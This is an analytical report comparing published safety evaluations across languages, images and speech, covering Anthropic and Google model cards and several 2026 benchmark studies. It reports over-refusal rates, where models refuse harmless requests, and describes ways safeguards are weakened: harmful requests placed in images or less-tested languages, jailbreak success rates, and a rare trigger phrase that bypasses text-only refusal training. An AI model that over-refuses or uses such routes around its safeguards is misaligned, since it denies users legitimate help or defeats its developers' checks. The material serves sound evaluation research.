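Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives separate figures for each language. In the basic test, Anthropic sends the model single requests that clearly break its usage policy and measures the share that get a harmless response. The requests come from a handwritten set of 6,000 prompts and are run in English, Arabic, French, Korean, Mandarin, Russian and Hindi, which is new in this card.

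The table shows unsafe-response rates, calculated by subtracting the harmless-response rates from 100%. The last column shows how often Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests on sensitive topics.

| Language | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Over-refusal, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.52% | 1.40% | 1.00% | 0.37% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 0.41% | 1.96% | 1.05% | 0.35% |
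| Mandarin | 0.36% | 0.34% | 2.66% | 1.61% | 0.56% |
| French | 0.28% | 0.18% | 1.54% | 1.00% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.36% | 2.91% | 1.64% | 0.82% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 0.17% | 2.08% | 1.61% | 1.06% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 0.18% | 1.81% | 1.21% | 1.09% |

Anthropic describes the differences between languages for the two Opus models as minimal, and in percentage points they are. But both models reverse the usual pattern, in which no language is safer than English. Opus 4.6 gave unsafe answers about seven times as often in English as in Arabic, and more than twice as often as in Russian, its next-worst language. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 follow the usual pattern, with their largest gaps in Korean, at 1.5 percentage points for Sonnet and 0.6 for Haiku. So the direction of the gap can differ on the same test, even among one developer's models.

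The English result for Opus 4.6 is probably not due to chance. Anthropic gives no margins of error by language, but the margin on the overall rate is 0.05 points. If that margin is for a 95% confidence interval, it implies about 55,000 answers, or nearly 8,000 per language. If the answers are also independent, the half-point difference between English and Russian would have a margin of about 0.25 points.

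Grading errors could still explain the higher rate in English. If the true unsafe-response rate were 0.3% in every language, a grader that wrongly flagged 0.6% of safe English answers, but none in other languages, would produce rates close to those Anthropic published.

The reversal may also reflect a general reluctance to answer, since Opus 4.6 was safest in Arabic and Hindi and also refused harmless requests most often in those languages. Per 1,000 requests of each kind, it answered about eight fewer harmful ones in Arabic than in English and refused about seven more harmless ones. Anthropic interprets the over-refusal figures as a sign that the model's caution differs slightly between languages.

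Early in training, Anthropic noticed that Opus 4.6 was refusing too many harmless requests, traced the problem to requests with images, and reduced it in later training. Its results for harmless requests include some with images but no separate refusal rate for them, so the size of the problem before and after the fix is unknown.

### A harder test in English only

Anthropic says recent models almost never fail its basic tests, so it built a harder set. It generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests in each of 14 policy areas, then rewrote the harmful ones to make their intent less obvious and added elaborate justifications to the harmless ones.

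Anthropic ran this harder set only in English. Opus 4.6 gave unsafe answers to 0.82% of the harmful requests, compared with 0.36% on the basic test, and Anthropic concluded that the harder requests caused some additional failures. But the 0.36% is an average over seven languages, and only the breakdown by language shows that the English rate on the basic test was 0.89%. So in English, Opus 4.6 did no worse on the harder requests than on the basic ones. The harder set also left out high-yield explosives, which the basic test included.

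### Pooled rates in later cards

Anthropic's reporting on languages expanded and then became less detailed. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports abridged single-turn tests in English only. The February 2026 card has the full table above. The July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reports tests in the same seven languages but gives one pooled rate for single-turn harmful requests.

That rate of unsafe responses was 3.66% when Anthropic tested the model through its programming interface and 1.46% on claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot. The chatbot adds a system prompt, standing instructions that include safety guidance. It also always lets Opus 5 reason before answering, whereas the 3.66% figure averages results with and without reasoning, so the system prompt may not explain the whole difference.

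A pooled rate of 3.66% is compatible with very different results by language. All seven languages could have had a rate of 3.66%, or six could have had 2% and the seventh almost 14%. The even results for Opus 4.6 make the second case unlikely, but the Opus 5 figure alone doesn't exclude it. In child safety, however, Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 100.00% of single harmful requests across all the tested languages, so it can't have done worse in any one of them.

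Opus 5's pooled unsafe-response rate is about ten times that of Opus 4.6, but the two rates are not directly comparable because Anthropic changed the test in between. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the appendix to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes one change, a new category on illegal drugs. On the revised test, Opus 4.6's rate was 0.73%, double its earlier figure.

According to the summary, Mythos Preview gave unsafe responses 2.16% of the time, with minimal differences between the seven languages. However, it failed on more than a quarter of the drug requests, so the subject of a request mattered far more than its language, at least among these seven.

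Comparisons on the same version of the test are more reliable. In the July results, Opus 5's rate was 1.1 points higher than the rate for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, a larger difference than any between languages for Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's weaker result mainly to answers about illegal substances and disordered eating that sometimes gave too much practical detail.

### Reading the signs in Gemini model cards

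Google DeepMind publishes a model card for each Gemini model with a short table of automated safety tests. The table has separate rows for text, multiple languages, and image prompts answered in text. Each entry is the difference between the new model's score and an earlier model's.

The safety scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) appear to be the percentage of test requests on which a model breaks Google's safety policies, so a minus sign means fewer violations. The card describes the entries as increases or decreases "in performance", which suggests that a minus sign means a worse model. But the text entry is −10.4, and the card describes Gemini 3 Pro as outperforming its predecessor on safety. Since July 2026, Google has also printed "Lower is better" beside the safety rows.

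Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that, compared with Gemini 3 Pro, the violation rate rose by 0.11 percentage points for multilingual requests and fell by 0.33 points for image requests. That is roughly one more violation per 900 multilingual requests and one fewer per 300 image requests. Neither change is large enough to matter much, and Google labels the multilingual increase "non-egregious".

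Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) reports that the model's violation rate was 21.7 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's on images, but only 1.84 points lower in multiple languages. The older model must therefore have violated policy on at least 21.7% of the image requests. The rate of unjustified refusals also fell by 14.41 points, so the new model did not become safer simply by refusing more requests.

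3.1 Flash-Lite improved far more than 3.1 Pro, but that doesn't show it is safer with images. It may have started from a much worse position, so its rate could still be higher than Pro's.

### Why a change cannot show the gap

Let T be a model's violation rate on the text test and M its rate on the multilingual test. The gap between them is

gap = M(new) − T(new).

Google's table gives the change from the old model to the new one in the multilingual result, M(new) − M(old), and in the text result, T(new) − T(old). Subtracting the second change from the first shows how much the gap between M and T changed, but the size of the new model's gap also depends on the old model's gap. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the entries are +0.10 for text and +0.11 for multilingual. Both invented cases below would produce those entries.

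| | Text | Multilingual | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00% | 1.00% | 0 |
| Case A, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.10% | 1.11% | 0.01 |
| Case B, Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00% | 20.00% | 19.00 |
| Case B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.10% | 20.11% | 19.01 |

In case A the model is almost equally safe in the two tests, and in case B it fails about 18 times as often in the multilingual one. A reader of the card can't tell which case is closer to the truth. The same problem applies to the gap between images and text.

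Even the change in the gap is meaningful only if the multilingual test uses the same requests as the text test. Google describes the multilingual test only as an "Automated safety policy evaluation across multiple languages", so the requests may differ.

### Five Gemini Flash updates

The table shows how these figures changed over several releases of Google's Flash models, the faster and cheaper Gemini models. It combines Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) with the 2026 cards *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. Changes are in percentage points, and lower is better.

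| New model | Compared with | Text | Multilingual | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash, December 2025 | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 |
| 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 |
| 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 |
| 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 |

Multilingual violations rose with 3.8 Flash by almost exactly as much as they had fallen with 3.6 Flash. Google described the fall as 3.6 Flash outperforming its predecessor, and the rise as safety in non-English languages having "regressed slightly". Text safety improved a little with 3.8 Flash, so if the text and multilingual tests are matched, the gap between their violation rates widened by 5.8 points. The multilingual rate for 3.8 Flash must be at least 5.4%, because it rose by 5.4 points and the earlier rate can't have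 been below zero.

Unjustified refusals also rose by 1.1 points in 3.8 Flash, so the model did not become more permissive everywhere. The multilingual figure is an average, so if the test gives ten languages equal weight, a rise of 5.4 points could mean 5.4 points in each language, or 54 points in one and no change in the others.

Google says that human reviewers found the flagged losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. This would make the rise less worrying, but all eight Gemini cards discussed here include the same sentence, whether multilingual safety had improved or worsened. Google doesn't say how many of the additional multilingual violations were false positives.

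The image score did not change in four consecutive releases, even though Google expects some variation in its automated results. The most likely reason is that the Flash models already had almost no violations on this test. If so, the test is too easy to detect further improvement, and a harder set of image requests could give a very different result.

The four changes since 3 Flash add up to a fall of about 3.1 points for multiple languages and 4.5 for text. Google warns that it keeps revising its tests and that figures from different model cards are not directly comparable, so the 1.4-point difference may not mean that Gemini's language gap has widened.

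The Flash models also accept audio, but the tables have no row for it. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists separate cards for the company's audio models.

### Multilingual ability is not multilingual refusal

Some multilingual results in safety reports are not about harmful requests. For example, OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* covers a model that labels content according to a written safety policy. OpenAI tested the model's multilingual performance with MMMLU, a set of general-knowledge exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages.

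A high score shows that the model can answer exam questions in, say, Hindi, but not that it can recognise a threat in Hindi, which often depends on slang or local references. Poor ability in a language would be a good reason to distrust the model's safety labels in that language, but good ability is only weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because knowledge scores barely predicted unsafe answers in the ten-country test.

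### Small gaps in major languages and large gaps elsewhere

A developer can report a gap near zero in widely used languages while its model fails badly in others. The 2023 Brown University test of GPT-4 covered four of the seven languages that Anthropic now uses. GPT-4's unsafe-response rate was 1.0% in English and averaged 4.3% in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. A safety report limited to those four languages would have shown an average gap of about 3 points and left out Zulu, where the gap was 52 points.

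Testing Zulu would not have been enough to reveal the problem if the developer then averaged the results according to how much people use each language. Suppose that 1% of harmful requests are in Zulu, and that the model answers 53% of those and 1% of the requests in other languages. The overall rate would be 1.5%, which could be mistaken for a small weakness across all languages when there is a severe one in Zulu.

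Widely used languages are also likely to be the ones with the most safety training. The Frontier Model Forum says that safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of high-resource ones. Good results in widely used languages are therefore weak evidence of how models perform in others.

Testing only plain requests can also hide a gap. Opus 4.6 gave unsafe answers to 0.13% of the plain Arabic requests in Anthropic's test, but to 21.1% of the disguised Arabic requests in the ten-country test. The outside testers labeled answers more strictly, which may explain some of the difference, but the low Arabic rate holds only for plain requests.

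None of this proves that Claude or Gemini is much less safe in low-resource languages. In the recent repeat of the MultiJail test, most models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were about as safe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as in high-resource languages. But Anthropic's seven-language results and Google's pooled changes don't show how safe their models are in languages such as Zulu and Hmong, where GPT-4 was weakest.

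### What the industry has asked for

Both companies' reporting falls short of what the Frontier Model Forum recommended in July 2026. Its brief deals mainly with weapons and advanced cyberattacks, but much of the advice applies to any test of refusal. The Forum recommends that developers break results down by language (and dialect or script where relevant), type of harm and the method used to get the harmful answer, rather than rely on a single overall score. It also recommends checking model judges in each language, and testing the model and the finished product separately to find out which one failed.

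Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test with government bodies from several countries, using more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. The model judges disagreed with human experts most in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has a great deal of digital text, so developers need to check model judges even in high-resource languages.

The Forum suggests dividing languages into tiers. Developers would test priority languages in full and others more lightly, and would set a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages. Tests of deliberate attempts to get past safeguards should cover more languages than tests of ordinary use, because an attacker can choose any language. The Forum also wants multilingual tests to include images and audio.

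According to the Forum, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognise the need to strengthen multilingual capabilities and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultural contexts. This is a weak commitment, because a developer can recognise the need without testing any particular language by any particular date.

The cards published since then show little movement in this direction. Opus 5's card, published five months after the New Delhi commitments, covers the same seven languages as Opus 4.6's and gives less detail on harmful requests. Google's September card for 3.8 Flash has the same single multilingual row as its card from the previous November. It is too early to judge the effect of the Forum's brief, which came out only 17 days before the Opus 5 card. Developers may also be running tests they don't publish, and the Forum advises keeping the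 most dangerous test material private.

Publishing rates by language would not reveal any of that material, and developers have already done much of the work. Anthropic ran its Opus 5 requests in seven languages, so it should be able to produce the same table as in February. Google needs each model's score to calculate the changes it publishes. Covering under-represented languages would take more work, because developers would need native speakers to write the requests and check the grading.

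## Harmful requests made through images

Most current chatbots accept pictures as well as text, and users can put a harmful request into a picture in several ways. A model needs different things to handle each one, but researchers tend to report all the resulting failures as failures of "multimodal" safety. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from grouping these methods together.

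### Three situations that studies mix

The simplest case is a harmful text request with an image added. The text contains the whole request, so the model could refuse based on the text alone. This modality gap is the easiest to measure because the tester can send the same text with and without the image.

The harmful words can instead appear inside the image, in print or handwriting, while the typed text only refers to them. The model then has to read the words and treat them as seriously as typed text.

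Sometimes the harm in a request appears only when its text and image are combined. A question about the quietest hour to visit and a photograph of a jewellery shop's back door are each harmless, but together they may suggest a burglary. To make a text-only version for comparison, the tester has to state the combined meaning in words, which can make the harm more obvious than it was in the original pair.

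### Refusal rates in the MMAligner test

In *MMALIGNER* (August 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues proposed a way to retrain models that refuse harmful requests less often when the requests include an image. They first measured the problem on 972 samples in eight categories of harm from MM-SafetyBench, a public test set. Each request had a text-only version and a version with both text and an image.

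| Model | Refused, text only | Refused, text and image | Fall in points | Share of refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.56% | 0.62% | 40.94 | 99% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30.35% | 4.01% | 26.34 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.00% | 49.79% | 32.21 | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.23% | 49.28% | 26.95 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02% | 57.00% | 26.02 | 31% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03% | 46.91% | 22.12 | 32% |

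The first four models, which have downloadable weights, refused 57.5% of the text-only requests on average and 25.9% of those with images. That is a fall of 31.61 percentage points, or more than half of the text-only rate. The paper gives the 31.61 with a percent sign, but subtracting the rates shows that it is in percentage points, as are the falls for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

Refusal rates could also fall because the picture makes the request vaguer. In the first of two checks on this, Zhang, Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash to judge whether the two versions of each request had the same intent. GPT-5.4-mini labelled 97% of the unsafe pairs as matching and Gemini-3-Flash 98%, so changed intent can account for only a small part of the falls in refusal rates. However, two requests can have the same intent even if one is less explicit. The judges were given both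 versions, which made the match easy to recognize, while the model under test was given only the version with the picture and had to work out the intent.

The second check examined how the four open models answered the requests with images that they did not refuse. GPT-5.4-mini classified each answer as addressing the harmful intent, addressing it partly or going off topic. Between 83% and 98% of the answers addressed it at least partly, depending on the model, so failure to understand the requests explains little of the gap. Even assuming that every unrefused text-only answer was on topic, the models engaged with the harmful intent 20 to 31 percentage points more often when there was an image.

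This second check is weaker than the first because it seems to rest on small samples. LLaVA-NeXT did not refuse about 930 requests with images, but its reported shares of 25%, 68.75% and 6.25% are consistent with a sample of 16 answers. The other three sets of percentages are consistent with samples of roughly 80 to 120. Most of LLaVA-NeXT's answers were also only partly on the harmful topic.

An on-topic answer is not necessarily harmful either, since it may be a safe completion. This matters most for GPT-5.4-mini, because OpenAI asks for such answers in its Model Spec. The second check did not include either commercial model. Their falls of 26 and 22 points are therefore good evidence that an image changes how they respond, but weaker evidence that it makes them more dangerous.

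### What changes when the text stays harmful

A second study from the same month seems at first to contradict the MMAligner result. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test called VISAFE-EVAL from 472 harmful requests. They tested ten open-weight vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text. Six of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen family.

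The test pairs each of three kinds of text with each of eight image conditions. The text is either the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction that asks how to do the activity the picture shows. The image conditions are no image, a blank one, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, and the harmful request written out in three styles. This gives 24 versions of each request, or about 11,300 prompts per model. GPT-4o labelled each answer as refusal or compliance.

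The table shows the refusal rates that matter most here.

| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful words in image | Neutral text, harmful picture | Unrelated harmless text, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.1% | 95.1% | 89.2% | 25.4% |
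| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.6% | 88.7% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 93.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 97.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% | 17.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.5% | 89.2% | 57.8% | 5.5% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.4% | 87.1% | 55.4% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 17.4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 67.8% | 61.7% | 10.4% | 3.5% |
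| Average | 92.6% | 90.9% | 87.5% | 65.3% | 18.0% |

When the text was explicitly harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of requests regardless of the image. Adding a harmful picture changed the average refusal rate by less than two percentage points.

Harmful pictures lowered refusal in Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 13.8 points, but the same pictures raised it in Qwen3-VL-2B by 10 points. In about half of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched from refusing to complying, it mentioned the image before it complied. A blank image had the same effect on Qwen3-VL-2B as a harmful one, so the presence of an image, rather than its content, apparently made this model stricter. Refusal also fell by 11.4 points in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, almost as much as in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although Li and colleagues treat the two Qwen models as the only exceptions.

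The last column measures over-refusal. It gives refusal rates for harmless questions paired with unrelated harmful pictures, so a low rate is desirable and doesn't mean that a model failed to notice the picture was harmful. Nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. With no image, the models refused under 7% of these questions, so a model that refuses a quarter of them because of an irrelevant picture is being too cautious.

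The neutral instruction is a better test of whether models react to harm in a picture. Models refused an average of 65% of these requests, and because the text is innocent, the pictures must have caused most of the refusals. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text and not the image. Their results support this when the text is explicitly harmful, but the picture clearly matters when the text is innocent and asks about the picture.

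Refusal rates fell less when the harmful request was written inside the image than when a picture replaced it. With the neutral instruction, the models refused an average of 87.5% of requests written in images, about five points below the rate for the same requests as plain text. Most of these models can evidently read a harmful sentence in an image and refuse it, although the refusal rate fell by 17.5 points for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and 13.3 points for Qwen3-VL-2B.

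### How far the two studies conflict

The studies agree more closely than their headline results suggest. MMAligner compared text requests with versions that expressed the same intent through text and a picture together, and found that refusal fell by an average of 32 points. The closest condition in VISAFE-EVAL paired a neutral instruction with a harmful picture, and average refusal was 27 points lower than for the text-only request.

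Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the only model in both tests, follows the same pattern. Its refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in MMAligner. In VISAFE-EVAL, it fell by 28.6 points when the harmful content was in the picture, but by 13.8 points when the text stayed harmful. Most of the apparent conflict between the two tests therefore comes from whether the typed text was still harmful.

The two falls don't measure quite the same thing, however. MMAligner checked that its pairs had the same intent, whereas VISAFE-EVAL deliberately changed the text and the image separately. If a picture leaves out part of the original request, answering the neutral instruction may be reasonable.

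Zhang, Li and colleagues call the loss of refusal a general phenomenon, but the refusal rates of four of the stronger models in VISAFE-EVAL fell by only five to nine points, even when the harmful content was in the picture. The choice of requests may explain the difference, if images mainly weaken refusal of requests that a model was already less sure about. Li and colleagues selected requests that models consistently refused as text, and they limit their conclusions to such clear cases. GPT-5.4-mini refused only 83% of MMAligner's requests as text, which suggests that more of them were borderline.

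### Harm that only the combination reveals

In *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 1,087 safety cases in which the picture and the text are both innocent, a type of case that neither earlier study concentrates on. They tested 16 models on these cases and used a small model, GPT-5-nano, to judge the answers.

Gemini 3 Pro responded safely in 66.6% of the cases, second to Qwen3-VL-8B at 70.3%. These averages combine several skills. In the cases about giving practical help with harm, which come closest to ordinary refusal, Gemini was safe only 40.5% of the time and Qwen 61.4%. Gemini was safe 82.9% of the time when the model needed to warn about a danger that was visible in the picture but that the user hadn't mentioned. It seems to be good at spotting hazards and much worse at withholding help from someone who means harm. Google reports its own image scores only as changes from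 one model to the next, so they can't show whether Gemini has this weakness.

Low scores for practical help with harm also need to be compared with care. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 43.8%, only slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, even though it refused fewer than 1% of the requests with images in MMAligner. The most likely explanation is that the older model often fails to give useful help with any request, harmful or not.

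CSR-Bench also includes 296 harmless requests that look alarming until the model considers the picture, such as a question about violence in a video game.

| Model | Safe on harmful combinations | Answered harmless requests normally |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.3% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.9% | 84.5% |
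| Ovis2.5-9B | 36.2% | 90.0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored less than four points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on safety, a difference small enough to be chance. But it failed on more than a third of the harmless requests, while Gemini failed on fewer than 7%. Gemini therefore distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones much better, despite its poor record on requests for practical help with harm.

The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before answering was less safe and less likely to refuse harmless requests, so reasoning seems to have made it more willing to answer in general. Results in VISAFE-EVAL suggest a similar effect, as Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of the time when given a harmful picture and the neutral instruction, while its reasoning version refused only 50.8% of the time. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Grok in the Stanford test of text requests, so its effect may depend on the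 model and the medium.

To measure the modality gap, Liu and colleagues used a Gemini model to merge each picture and question into a single written request. Twelve of the thirteen models with published comparisons were less safe with the picture than with the written version. The average gap across all thirteen, which did not include Gemini 3 Pro, was about seven points. Part of this gap may come from the rewriting, since the written request states the connection between the picture and the question, which the model would otherwise have to infer.

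Most of the failures would have happened without a picture, though. Qwen2.5-VL-7B responded safely in 46.4% of the cases with pictures and only about 56% of the written versions. Poor judgment about implied harm accounts for more of its unsafe answers than the switch from text to pictures does.

All thirteen models also did worse on the harmless requests when they came with a picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, lost 8.3 points on the harmful cases and 13.5 on the harmless ones. The models became worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. If images had only made them more permissive, they should have refused fewer harmless requests.

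### Language and image tests of the same four models

Few studies test the same commercial models both in languages other than English and in media other than text. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did so in January 2026 for those three models and Grok 4.1 Fast, but its language tests and media tests measure different abilities.

The table shows their results converted to unsafe-response rates. The text column averages the three text sets, out of five, that deal most directly with harmful requests. It leaves out a test of social bias and a set on broader values. The image column averages four sets of pictures with text. The last two columns cover jailbreak attempts.

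| Model | Text | Image and text | Text jailbreaks | Image jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.4% | 7.9% | 45.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.0% | 16.7% | 66.6% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.9% | 17.5% | 58.8% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 34.0% | 32.0% | 53.6% | 31.7% |

The text and image sets contain different requests, so the difference between their columns doesn't measure the effect of modality. Comparisons between models within a column are sounder. Qwen3-VL was about as safe as GPT-5.2 on plain text requests but gave unsafe answers twice as often as GPT-5.2 on requests with images, which suggests that its safety training transfers less well to images. Grok was by far the least safe model on both plain sets, with almost the same rate of unsafe answers on each.

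A model's resistance to text jailbreaks didn't reliably predict its resistance to image jailbreaks. GPT-5.2 was safest against both, but the other three models ranked in the opposite order on images from their order on text. The text tests included methods that adapt to the model's replies over several turns, while the image tests used only ready-made examples, so the much lower rates in the image column don't mean that images are safer.

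In the language test, which covered 18 languages, the models judged whether other people's requests and answers were safe, but did not respond to harmful requests themselves. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe items a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. On general harmful requests in 17 languages, all four models scored between 0.79 and 0.90, with small differences between languages.

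The differences were larger on a set based on national regulations and guidelines. When judging requests, GPT-5.2 scored between 0.74 in Japanese and 0.91 in Arabic and Portuguese, while Grok scored 0.61 in English and 0.40 in Hindi. These scores are useful evidence about which models to trust as judges, but they don't show whether a model would refuse, because it can recognise a harmful request in Hindi and still fulfil it.

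Ma and colleagues report that under one of the text jailbreaks, Grok 4.1 Fast responded safely 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese. They picked out the Chinese result as an extreme case among 30 jailbreaks, so it doesn't overturn the Stanford test's finding that Grok was less safe in English on plain requests. But it shows that a jailbreak can reverse a model's language gap.

The image results also depend heavily on the judge. One of the four image sets, SIUO, consists of 167 cases in which harmless text and a harmless picture combine to produce harm. Gemini 3 Pro responded safely in 95% of them, compared with 66.6% in CSR-Bench, but the two tests used different judges as well as different cases. Ma and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, which was built to classify text and could easily pass an answer that is dangerous only in combination with the picture.

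The same report's image jailbreaks include all 5,040 prompts in MM-SafetyBench, and 90.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers on this set were safe. MMAligner used a smaller selection of these prompts, and Gemini-3-Flash refused 46.9% of them. The models and selections differ, but the gap is so wide that many of the answers MMAligner counted as non-refusals were probably harmless. Harmful answers could therefore have risen much less than refusals fell.

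### When the output is an image

Users can also type a request for a harmful picture. Ma and colleagues sent 315 such requests to Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Each model refused about 21% of them. Nano Banana Pro either refused or produced a harmless picture 52% of the time, and Seedream did so 40% of the time. Nano Banana Pro often removed the harmful element and drew the rest, much as a text model does in a safe completion. Both models did worst on disturbing and violent content, some of which a developer's policy may allow.

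Refusal training that uses only text may also leave a model able to generate images of content it has learned to refuse in text. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, tested this at ETH Zurich with Janus-Pro, an open-weight model that generates both text and images. They used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content.

The team trained the model to produce pictures of feet in response to a very rare phrase, "secondary balance units". They then trained it to refuse requests for such pictures, using only text. The refusal training covered ordinary wording and deliberate misspellings but not the rare phrase. It also included harmless requests that the model should accept, to prevent over-refusal.

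After the text training, the model refused 89% of requests that mentioned feet in plain words and none of the requests for unrelated, permitted pictures. When the request used the rare phrase, it refused only 24%. The model could still draw feet when the researchers started it directly in image mode, where it could not first refuse in words, so the training had taught it to decline certain requests without removing its ability to fulfill them.

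This fits a wider pattern in the paper, in which models could draw things they could not describe. In one experiment, models learned to draw portraits of 600 invented people from their names. The portraits were accurate, but when asked in text about a person's hair or eye colour, the models did little better than guessing. If a model doesn't connect a phrase with its picture when working in text, a refusal it learned in text is unlikely to carry over to a request for the picture.

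The experiment used only one small model and three training runs. Refusal rates varied considerably between the runs, although the rare phrase lowered refusal in all of them. Because the researchers planted the phrase themselves, the experiment cannot show how often such gaps arise in ordinary training. They were thinking of online forums that use code words for harmful material, where a developer may not know which words to include in refusal training. A commercial service could still catch harmful pictures by checking them after they are generated, but the experiment did not include this safeguard.

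## Harmful requests made in speech

A spoken request usually contains the same words as a typed one, so speech is easier to match with text than images are. However, the model's input depends on how the developer built the voice assistant.

### Two ways to build a voice assistant

The older design chains three programs together. A speech recogniser transcribes what the user said, a text model answers the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call this design "cascaded" in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*. In the newer design, a single model takes in the sound directly, without a transcript. An encoder converts the recording into numbers, which the language model processes alongside any text.

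A cascaded assistant transcribes speech and passes the text to a text model, whose refusal training applies as usual. Refusal can still fail if the recogniser mistranscribes the word that makes a request harmful, or if the warning sign was the speaker's tone or apparent age, which the transcript omits. Gaps between languages also remain, because a request spoken in Zulu becomes a Zulu transcript, which the text model handles no better than typed Zulu.

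A model that takes in sound directly can use the speaker's voice as well as the words. But if its developer used mainly typed examples to teach it to refuse harmful requests, it may fail to refuse the same requests when they are spoken. It may also treat two speakers differently when they say the same words, which a cascaded assistant can do only if their transcripts differ.

A product can combine both designs. GPT-4o takes in sound directly, but when its voice feature launched, OpenAI also transcribed what the user and the model said and ran a text filter over the transcripts. If the model didn't refuse a harmful request, its answer still had to pass the filter.

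### GPT-4o in text and speech

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) directly compares refusal of text and spoken requests. OpenAI used Voice Engine, its speech synthesis model, to convert the requests in its existing text safety tests to speech. GPT-4o answered in speech, and an automatic classifier scored the transcript of each answer.

The card gives the share of answers that were not unsafe and the share that were not over-refusals. The table shows the remainders.

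| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 5% | 7% |
| Over-refusals | 19% | 18% |

The gap between text and speech is two percentage points, or between one and three allowing for rounding. GPT-4o was slightly more willing to answer in speech, both when it should have answered and when it should have refused. OpenAI concluded that refusals transferred well from text to audio and credited the model's training. The gap is far smaller than the drop in refusals caused by images in the MMAligner test, perhaps because a spoken request contains everything in the typed one.

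But a synthetic voice reading a written sentence is an easy case. OpenAI acknowledged that its method leaves out background noise, people talking over each other and differences in intonation. It also saw anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o's safeguards weakened when the sound quality was poor. The two-point gap therefore applies to clear recordings and could be larger for noisy ones.

OpenAI also checked whether GPT-4o treated speakers differently, using 27 voice samples from people in a wide range of countries. It found no overall difference in the model's refusals. All 27 samples were in English, so the check covers accent but not language. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, also probed the model, but the card gives no refusal rates by language.

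Some spoken requests have no typed equivalent, such as playing a recording and asking who is speaking. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to decline to identify people by their voices, and the released model did so correctly 98% of the time, up from 83% for an early version. It also wrongly declined 17% of the requests it should have answered, such as naming the source of a famous quotation. A cascaded assistant could not identify a voice, because its text model receives only a transcript.

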